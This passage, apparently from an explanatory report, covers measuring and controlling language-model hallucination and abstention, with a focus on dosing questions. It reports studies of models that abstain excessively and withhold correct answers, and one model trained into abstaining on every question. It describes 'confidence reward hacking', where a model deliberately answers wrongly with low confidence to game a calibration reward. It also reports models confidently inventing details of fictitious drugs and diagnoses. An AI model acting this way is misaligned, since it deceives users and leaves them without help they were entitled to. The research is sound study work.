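Counting identical texts would miss the agreement between "180 mg" and "one hundred and eighty milligrams". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning first, and then measures how evenly they spread over the groups. With p₁, p₂ and so on for the share of answers in each group, semantic entropy is

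H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

For the groups of eight, one and one answers above, H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.64. If all ten answers mean 180 mg, H = 0, and if they give ten different doses, H = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

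Besides the extra answers, the method needs a second model to judge which answers mean the same thing. Comparing ten answers in pairs takes up to 45 judgements. If that model put 15 and 150 mg per kilogram in the same group, the score would not reflect the disagreement. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* nevertheless recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate, and reports that it found errors more reliably than token-level confidence did.

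Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Suppose the dose used to be 20 mg per kilogram and the model learned the old label. For the 12 kg child, it answers 240 mg ten times out of ten. Agreement is 100%, semantic entropy is 0, and a hundred more samples would change neither. Repeated sampling measures how strongly the model favours an answer, and here the training data led it to favour the wrong one. The semantic entropy paper therefore claims to detect only arbitrary errors, not those a model learned from faulty data.

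*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow. All four kinds of detector it tested had clear trouble catching them. Adding the internal state of a second model, which may not have learned the same mistake, improved detection.

### Readings from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can read its internal activations, the numbers it computes between the question and the answer. They collect activations from questions where they know whether the model answered correctly, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from those activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes with AUROC values between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where the model's stated confidence predicted errors at close to chance. Running a probe takes very little compute, but training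 one requires labelled examples, and customers of most commercial models can't see the activations.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the moment before a model writes its first word. They compared its highest score for any token that would begin an answer with its highest score for any token that would begin something like "I don't know":

Δ = score of best answering token − score of best abstaining token.

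If Δ is 0 or more, the model leans towards answering. The tests covered ten models and three kinds of unanswerable question: those with no known answer, those about passages that did not contain the answer, and those for which a necessary document had been removed. Δ distinguished unanswerable from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. In about 98% of cases, its sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

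The models therefore contained information about unanswerability that only partly affected their decisions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer to about 5% of each model's components. Those in earlier layers favoured answering, while those in later layers favoured abstaining, often too weakly. A small classifier that read these components directly made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than Δ and cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

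These results cover only part of the problem, whether a question can be answered. A question about the dose for a 12 kg child is answerable, so a classifier of this kind would let a model answer it even if the model had learned the old label.

### Coverage and selective risk

Even with a signal, an operator has to choose a threshold. Two measures describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

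Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 20 at each of five confidence levels. It gets all 20 right at 0.99, 19 at 0.95, 17 at 0.85, 14 at 0.70, and 10 at 0.50. The last column gives the total score with a penalty of 9 points per error.

| Answers only above | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| 0.90 | 40% | 1 | 2.5% | 30 |
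| 0.80 | 60% | 4 | 6.7% | 20 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 10 | 12.5% | −20 |
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 20% | −100 |

The best score comes at 0.90, the threshold that the formula gives for L = 9. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. With a good signal, the curve stays low until coverage is high. With a useless signal, it would be flat at about 20%, because the system would withhold the same share of right answers as of wrong ones.

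In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026), eleven models listed the information a question required, rated their confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answered only if the average reached a threshold. The test was 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. At 0.90, coverage was 87.6% and selective risk (the error rate on answered questions) was 10.3%, compared with 13.1% when the models had to answer everything. The procedure takes three model calls per question instead of one. The scores call for some caution because Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, got as many questions right as GPT-5.5 when both answered directly, which suggests that something other than knowledge limited the results.

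Signals can be compared by the area under the curve, where lower is better. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals on GPT-4.1 mini with 50 hard science questions. Agreement between samples had the highest correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence had a smaller area under the curve than agreement (0.30 against 0.44). The sample was too small to rank the signals conclusively, and none was reliable enough to use alone. On competition mathematics, the model gave a usable confidence figure for only 3 of 50 problems. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the ranking of signals can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are identical. An operator should therefore draw the curve for the system's own questions.

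### Conformal abstention

A threshold of 0.90 works as intended only if the confidence scores are calibrated. Conformal abstention doesn't need calibrated scores because it sets the threshold from the system's past results. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with these steps.

1. Collect n questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and have the model answer them.
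2. Give each answer an uncertainty score, such as the inverse of the average token probability.
3. Choose the share of questions that the system should answer, written 1 − α.
4. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
5. Answer a new question if its score is at or below the cut-off. Otherwise reply "I don't know".

With 99 calibration questions and a target of 60%, the cut-off is the 60th lowest score. If the new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It has a 60% chance of being among the lowest 60, and so below the cut-off, even if the scores can't be read as probabilities.

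This guarantees how often the system answers. The guarantee that matters more to a parent is how often the answers are right. With c for the number of right answers in the calibration set, and 1 − β for a lower bound on the chance that a right answer passes the cut-off, Xu and colleagues derive

P(right, given that the system answers) ≥ (1 − β)/(1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

Suppose the model got 66 of the 99 questions right, and 54 of those right answers are among the 60 that pass. Then 1 − β is 54/67, or 0.806, and the lower bound on accuracy is 0.806/0.61 × 66/99 ≈ 0.88. In theory, abstaining on the rest raises accuracy from 67% to at least 88%.

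One step in the derivation is less rigorous than the word "guarantee" implies, because it treats c/n, the model's accuracy on the calibration set, as the model's true accuracy. With only 99 questions, that figure could easily be off by five percentage points, and the bound would change too. A larger calibration set would reduce this error.

The bound is also an average over all questions. A system could meet the 88% bound overall while getting half of its children's doses wrong, if such questions were rare. An operator who cares about children's doses needs a calibration set made up of questions about them. Earlier conformal methods instead limited the chance that a question receives a wrong answer, which Xu and colleagues rightly consider less useful. A system that answered one question in ten and got half of those wrong would give a wrong answer to only 5% of all questions, even though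 its answers would be unreliable.

The method also does not improve a weak signal. Across six datasets, Xu and colleagues' best score, which they calculate from the model's internal activations, gave an average accuracy of 75% on the questions the system answered.

Calibration depends on new questions resembling the old ones. Formally, the calibration questions and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. This assumption fails if a hospital calibrates the system on questions from pharmacists and then opens it to parents, or if a manufacturer revises a drug label after calibration.

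Terven and colleagues' results show what can happen then, although they used the simpler correction with α and β, which has no guarantee. They fitted it on trivia questions from TriviaQA. At a threshold of 0.65, the system answered 40% of new questions from the same set and got 77% of them right. With the same settings on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, it answered 21% and got only 37% of them right, which at that threshold scores worse than never answering.

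### The cost of abstaining too often

A system can achieve a very low selective risk by hardly ever answering. At a threshold of 0.85, Terven and colleagues' filter released answers to only two of 2,000 trivia questions. Both were correct, but the other 1,998 questions went unanswered.

Models also withhold many correct answers at less extreme settings. In Şenol's test at a threshold of 0.90, 68.7% of the abstentions were on questions that the same model answered correctly when it had to answer. The models lost about two right answers for every wrong one they avoided. By the scoring above, that is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about 2 points. A penalty that large is surely justified for an error in a child's dose, but not for one in a pub quiz.

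Şenol compares these abstentions to a physician referring a case to a specialist. The comparison holds only if the user has someone else to ask. The threshold formula relies on the same assumption, because it scores abstention as 0 for every user. That score is about right for a parent who can call a pharmacist, but a parent with a feverish child at night, no doctor nearby and no money for a consultation may end up guessing if the system abstains.

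The formula can take this into account. Suppose the parent will give some dose anyway, and has a probability g of getting it right alone. Abstaining then scores g − (1 − g)L instead of 0, and answering is better when

p − (1 − p)L > g − (1 − g)L, which simplifies to p > g.

The penalty does not affect the decision, because a wrong dose does the same harm whoever worked it out. If the parent alone would be right 60% of the time, a system that is 80% sure should answer, although it would abstain under the ordinary rule with L = 9. If the parent can phone a pharmacist who is right 99% of the time, the system should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, or at a slightly lower threshold to allow for the time saved.

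This argument has limits. Parents who guess may give too little, while a model can be wrong by a factor of ten. An exact figure from a chatbot may persuade someone to measure out 75 ml, a dose they would never have guessed. Some parents would give nothing and wait until morning, which is safe for a mild fever but dangerous for some other conditions. A system usually can't tell which kind of user it has, so any single threshold will be too strict for some and too lax for others. But it can ask whether the parent can reach a pharmacist or a doctor.

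An operator can also reduce what users lose when the system abstains. A system that cannot establish a dose can still repeat the parts of the label it has high confidence in, list the symptoms that need urgent care, and give the number of a poison centre.

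## Whether models abstain when they should

Language models often answer when they should abstain under the threshold formula. One reason is that most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know".

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right, even 5%, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on any test that marks answers only as right or wrong and gives abstentions 0.

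They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost 1 point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. The higher accuracy also doesn't show that o4-mini can answer more questions correctly. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

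Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a change that reduces false answers can appear to make the model worse. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from well-known leaderboards, and only one, WildBench, gave minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, a judge model marks replies to real users out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know", should get 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations should get 5 or 6.

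Some developers report scores that penalise errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how the company tested the model, uses a "net score" that adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. Under that rule, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than plain accuracy but not suitable everywhere. For a question about a child's dose of medicine, for example, 50% confidence would be far too low to justify answering.

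### What a hallucination rate divides by what

Published hallucination rates can be hard to compare because they divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. The SimpleQA results, for example, give three quite different pairs of figures depending on the total used.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Questions the model answered | 56.5% | 78.9% |
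| Questions the model did not get right | 24.8% | 96.7% |

The second row, selective risk, matters most to a parent who has just received an answer. The last row shows how often a model answered wrongly when it could have abstained. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the complement of this ratio as "abstention recall", which would be 75.2% for GPT-5-mini.

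A hallucination rate calculated as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions can make a reliable model look unreliable. A model that got 95 of 100 questions right and the other five wrong would have a rate of 100%, because it never abstained. A model that got five right, two wrong and abstained on 93 would have a rate of about 2%, although two of its seven answers were false. Readers therefore need the model's accuracy and the share of questions it answered alongside any hallucination rate.

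### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which each question includes its scoring rule. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention 0.75. A model should then answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Scoring a right answer 1, a wrong one −3, and an abstention 0 creates the same incentive, because these scores are the original ones minus 0.75, divided by 0.25.

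To test the idea, they asked four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple method for reducing hallucinations:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
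3. If they agree, the software returns the first answer. If not, it returns "I don't know".

The table gives average scores per question, first without this check and then with it.

| Model | No rubric, no penalty | No rubric, penalty of 1 | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
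| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is plain accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. With the check, Gemini's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, while its right answers fell by 10 percentage points. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and its right answers fell by 7 points. The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for both models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

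With the rubric stated, the check improved every score, but only the gains at a penalty of 1 came from abstaining. With no penalty, the rubric told the models never to abstain, so the researchers changed the method to pick the better of the two answers. The gains of 0.01 or 0.02 in that column therefore show only that a second attempt helps a little. The second column also shows that the check helps under a penalty even if nobody tells the model about the penalty.

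Telling the model the rule helps even without the check. When the prompt stated the rule, Grok's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude ordinarily declined about a third of the questions, some of which it could have answered correctly. When it was told to always guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%.

The models were still far too confident when penalties were higher. Even though the prompt stated the penalty, all four had negative scores without the check at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

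Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised and warn against using it to rank the models, because they used default settings and did not equalise costs. They acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without a rubric is closer to ordinary use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained ignores hedged ones such as "I would guess 1912". Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, but the team published its code, and readers can easily check the scoring argument themselves. All four companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

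### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In all but one case, the four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. That suggests they gave the threshold some weight, but the wording of a prompt can also make a model abstain more. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) separated the two effects. Its main test used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA.

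With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt, abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the stricter threshold also made the models abstain slightly less.

Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should decline it at 0.9 too, unless its estimate of being right has changed. On average, 13.5% of questions broke this pattern, but for one version the figure was 40%.

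The models might have failed because they could not estimate their chance of being right, so Moon supplied it. The prompt showed a model its own answer, gave the chance that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer. With an 80% chance, for example, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. The average score was 0.04, where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold still changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

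Applying the threshold in software outside the model gives an operator more control. Moon corrected the models' P(True) scores using questions with known answers and released only answers above the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.9, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% and then 4%, while accuracy on the answered questions rose from 71% to 82% and then 89%. But the correction didn't always carry over to other questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the system scored worse than one that never answered.

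These models are small, and the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. But larger models can also follow it poorly. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructions set the threshold at only 10%.

*I-CALM*, the paper on prompting mentioned above, provides another test with a commercial model. The prompt offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and added principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when

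p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7.

On PopQA, the model answered 56.4% of the questions, and 35.5% of its answers were wrong. That is a clear improvement on the ordinary prompt, with which it answered 97% and got 53.3% of those wrong. But a model that answered only when it had more than a 70% chance of being right would get fewer than 30% wrong. Its average score works out at

0.564 × (0.645 − 0.355) + 0.436 × 0.4 ≈ 0.34,

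while never answering would have earned 0.40.

A simpler prompt scored higher under the same payoffs. *I-CALM* tested an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, and GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, got 22% of those wrong, and scored about 0.45. With the same instruction, a small Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions, so an operator can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will suit another. Ranking GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and releasing the top 56.4% gave an error rate of 32.3%, which was also slightly better than letting the model decide whether to answer.

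### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also change the model itself by rewarding abstention during reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues gave two small models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a separate reward r for "I don't know". They trained the models on about 8,000 questions and tested them on about 100. The questions below are from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

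| Model | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | No training, must answer | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | No training, must answer | 46.8% | 53.2% | 0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

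At a reward of 0.3, Qwen made about a third as many errors as before training, but its share of right answers also fell by 19.5 percentage points. If it had withheld 41% of its answers at random, right answers would have fallen by about 28 points and wrong ones by only 13, so it had learned something about which questions to decline.

Granite, by contrast, stopped answering altogether. A likely reason is that a model that is right 46.8% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones averages a reward of 0.468 − 0.532 = −0.064 per answer. That is better than abstaining if abstaining scores −0.25, but worse if abstaining scores 0. Changing the reward for abstaining can therefore switch a model with poor self-knowledge from almost always answering to almost never answering, with few useful results in between.

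The method also depends on the model sometimes abstaining before training. On open-ended mathematics problems, untrained Granite declined only 0.03% of the time, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues then first trained the model on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from about 50% to 26%, while its right answers fell from about 50% to 35%. With so few test questions, differences of a few points mean little, but the collapse to 100% abstention is too large to be chance.

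Moon trained the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 to follow stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tried others. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more because the threshold is more lenient. At 0.75, it answered about 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words." A later version, trained on four thresholds, correctly answered less as the threshold rose, but the same line made it answer 93% of the questions. An operator who relies on trained abstention should therefore test it with the exact prompt the product uses.

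### Comparing methods at the same answer rate

A trained model may make fewer errors only because it answers fewer questions. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers overall, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Finding out which model abstains better requires comparing them at the same coverage, the share of questions answered.

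Zhang and colleagues also separate two ways in which training can reduce errors. The model can get more questions right, or it can get better at choosing which answers to withhold. If r₀ is the error rate before anyone applies an abstention method and c is coverage, the selective risk is

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong.

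Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which it would originally have got wrong, and makes a net 5 fewer errors on the 70 it still answers. That leaves 40 − 24 − 5 = 11 errors in 70 answers, or 15.7%. If an external threshold withheld 30 equally well-chosen answers from the original model, 16 errors would remain in 70 answers, or 22.9%. Both methods withhold 24 wrong answers, so the trained model's error rate is lower only because of the net 5 errors it corrected.

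In a paper from October 2026, researchers compared external thresholds with TruthRL, a training method that scores right answers 1, abstentions 0 and errors −1. They used three open models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that TruthRL's models declined, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold based on semantic entropy and 59.5% for one based on ordinary answer probabilities. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

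Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer correctly, then used a probe of their internal activations to decide which answers to release. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this one's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. The advantage is modest, and the method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, but it also lets the operator change how often the model answers without retraining it.

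In these tests, TruthRL's answer rate barely changed when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. Jha and colleagues saw a large change with Granite, whose abstention rate went from 7% to 100%. The results don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and training differed, but neither suggests that adjusting the reward is an easy way to set a chosen answer rate. An external threshold seems to be an easy way, but accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so the developer has to refit the probe after that training.

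### When a reward for confidence encourages wrong answers

A developer can ask a model for a confidence figure with each answer and reward it when the figure matches how likely the answer is to be correct, instead of rewarding abstention. With a carelessly chosen reward, a model can get a higher reward by deliberately giving wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

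Take a reward based on the Brier score. With confidence c, a right answer earns −(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². A model that is 60% sure of its answer and honestly reports 60% expects

0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × (−0.36) = −0.24.

If the model instead gives a deliberately wrong answer and reports 1% confidence in it, it scores −0.0001. The second reply is almost perfectly calibrated but useless to the person who asked.

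Adding 1 point for a right answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly then has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36, while a deliberate error still earns at most 0. In general, an honest model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p², which is better than a deliberate error whenever p is above 0.

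However, the balance between accuracy and calibration in the reward matters. If the developer doubles the weight on calibration, an honest answer earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, where p is the model's chance of getting the question right. That is positive when p is 60% (0.12) but negative when p is 30% (−0.12). The model would then do best by answering easy questions honestly and deliberately failing hard ones. Tan and colleagues show that this selective failure can arise on practical datasets, and that reward schemes designed to prevent it are resistant to it.

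They also connect safe confidence rewards to the open rubric. Suppose a model has to play the threshold quiz at every threshold t between 0 and 1, and answers whenever its reported confidence c is above t. If the quizzes have weights of 2(1 − t), the total rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −c².

This equals the Brier reward plus 1 point for a correct answer. A developer can give high thresholds more weight if a product will mostly handle questions with serious consequences.

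If a model in a dosing system deliberately gave a wrong answer and marked it with 1% confidence, an external threshold would hide that answer from the parent. But the system would also have lost an answer that might have been right 30% or 40% of the time, and any chance of improving it. If the product showed the answer without the confidence figure, the parent would see only a wrong dose.

### Medicines that do not exist

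Asking for the dose of an invented medicine is a good test of abstention, because no dose can be right. The right response is to report that the medicine cannot be found and ask the user to check the name. In *Drug or Pokémon?*, a January 2026 preprint, Henry, Smith and colleagues examined whether models can distinguish real medicines from invented ones.

Drug names make this harder because their endings often indicate a class, as "-olol" does for beta blockers. A model can use the ending to write a plausible description of a drug it knows nothing about. According to Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), Olmo 3 showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51% to 59% of the drugs tested, and seemed to base its answers on the ending for another 12% to 18%. This shortcut may still produce the right class for a real drug, but it also leads the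 model to describe invented drugs confidently.

*What's in a Name?* (2026) looked at where the details come from when models describe fictitious drugs as real. The researchers sampled 70 such replies from various models, and two annotators compared every claim in them with information about real drugs.

- In 31% of the replies, every claim matched a real drug.
- In 47%, some claims matched a real drug and others were made up.
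- In 21%, none of the claims matched a real drug.

The models commonly treated the invented name as a brand name or alias of a real drug and copied that drug's properties. These figures cover only wrong replies, so they do not measure how often models accept an invented name. A claim-by-claim check could miss this error because a dose copied from a real beta blocker may match that drug's label. A system that looked up the exact name could abstain before the model wrote any dose.

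Models can also invent an answer when the question refers to something the user never supplied. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini medical questions but left out the images. In 18% of cases, the models made up a diagnosis, drawing on assumptions about the patient's demographic group. Software can easily detect a missing image, so an operator could check for one before sending the question to the model.

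### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to how developers train and test models, not to an inherent defect. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two papers treat "I don't know" answers.

Mohsin and colleagues' first proof uses a technique called diagonalisation. It lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question, whatever its size or training.

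They also claim that every model fails on infinitely many questions. The claim is correct, but their construction doesn't prove it. It assigns question k to model k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model still faces only one question. Assigning the questions to models in the order 1, then 1, 2, then 1, 2, 3, and so on fixes the proof, because every model then comes up infinitely often.

The theorem is sound, but it defines the truth to contradict the models' answers. Real facts, such as the dose on a medicine's label, don't depend on what a model says. The proof also counts any output other than the defined truth as a hallucination, so if model 7 replies "I don't know" to question 7, that counts as a hallucination even though the model has asserted nothing false.

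Another of their proofs concerns the halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer this correctly for every program. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that any model that tries to answer it must be wrong infinitely often. They acknowledge that a model could refuse to answer, but say this "reveals incompleteness". Their theorem allows only two outputs, yes and no.

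A system can avoid errors if it can say "I don't know" as well as "yes" or "no". To judge whether programs eventually stop, for example, it could run each one for a million steps, answer "yes" if the program stops, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered, but its answers would always be right.

Their argument from memory has the same limit. A model of finite size can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, so it must lack some of them, but it produces a falsehood only if it guesses at the missing ones. Kalai and colleagues also accept that some questions will always be unanswerable. Both papers therefore support the conclusion that no model can answer everything correctly, but neither proves that a model must give false answers if it may decline.

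A system can avoid every false answer and still abstain too often to be useful. A program that held 100 accurate drug labels and answered "I don't know" about every other product would not invent a dose, but it couldn't help with any other medicine. A general chatbot has to identify gaps in its knowledge across millions of subjects, using the imperfect confidence signals described earlier. Mohsin and colleagues themselves include tests that treat uncertainty as error among the causes of hallucination, so on that point they agree with Kalai and colleagues about what developers should change.

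## Medication dosing errors and a worked dosing question

A wrong dose can come from faulty arithmetic, a wrong belief about the medicine, or a missing or misread fact about the patient. Researchers have tested language models on all three, but often on models that developers have since replaced.

The delay between testing and publication can be long. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, by Chase, Most and colleagues, was published in November 2025, but its tests were run in autumn 2023 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each model proposed medicines for seven invented intensive-care patients, and seven specialist pharmacists reviewed every proposal. The pharmacists reported a potentially life-threatening recommendation in 8 of 49 reviews for GPT-4 and 28 of 49 for Claude 2. Those rates are alarming, but the paper is a poor guide to current models because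 all four it tested were more than two years old when it appeared.

### Arithmetic

Models were already good at simple dose calculations in 2024. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (2025) compared three models with 101 nurses from children's and neonatal departments on nine calculation questions between June and August 2024. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.0 answered every question correctly, the nurses averaged 93%, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 66%, or about six of the nine.

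Nine questions are too few to show that a model is safe. A model that got 28% of such questions wrong would still have about a 5% chance of answering nine in a row correctly. The speed comparison is also doubtful. The models took between 16 and 75 seconds and the nurses an average of 27 minutes, but the nurses' times varied widely, probably because a few of them left the survey open while they did something else.

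Questions of this kind usually state the dose per kilogram, so a model can get full marks without knowing anything about the medicine.

### Wrong facts about the medicine

GPT-4o did worse when it had to know what the right prescription was. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (2025) tested four products in August 2025 on 60 paediatric cases written for the study. Thirty cases had no error, 12 had a wrong dose, eight had a wrong frequency and ten had a wrong choice of drug. The models had to decide whether each case had an error and explain any they found, and naming the wrong error counted as a miss. These are the results in English for three of the products.

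| Product | Errors found | Correct prescriptions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 29 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| GPT-5 | 27 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 22 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 11 of the 30 correct prescriptions. The paper's figures for the errors it found do not add up to the reported total.

With only 30 cases in each group, differences of two or three cases are weak evidence that one product is better than another. Copilot was also running on GPT-5 by then, according to the paper. The false alarms are more informative, because every product flagged at least a fifth of the correct prescriptions as wrong. The cases were easier than real ones, since each was complete and contained at most one error. Results also varied by language, with GPT-5 judging 81.7% of the cases correctly in English and 75.0% in Arabic.

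Opioid conversions show more clearly how a wrong fact can spoil correct arithmetic. When doctors switch a patient from one opioid painkiller to another, they must convert the dose because the drugs differ in strength. In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*, Marton, Corpman and colleagues tested thirteen commercial models on this task. They counted an answer as tightly accurate if it was within 15% of the expected dose, and broadly accurate if it was between 0.6 and 1.7 times that dose. For an expected dose of 60 mg, the tight range is 51 to 69 mg and the broad range is 36 to 102 mg.

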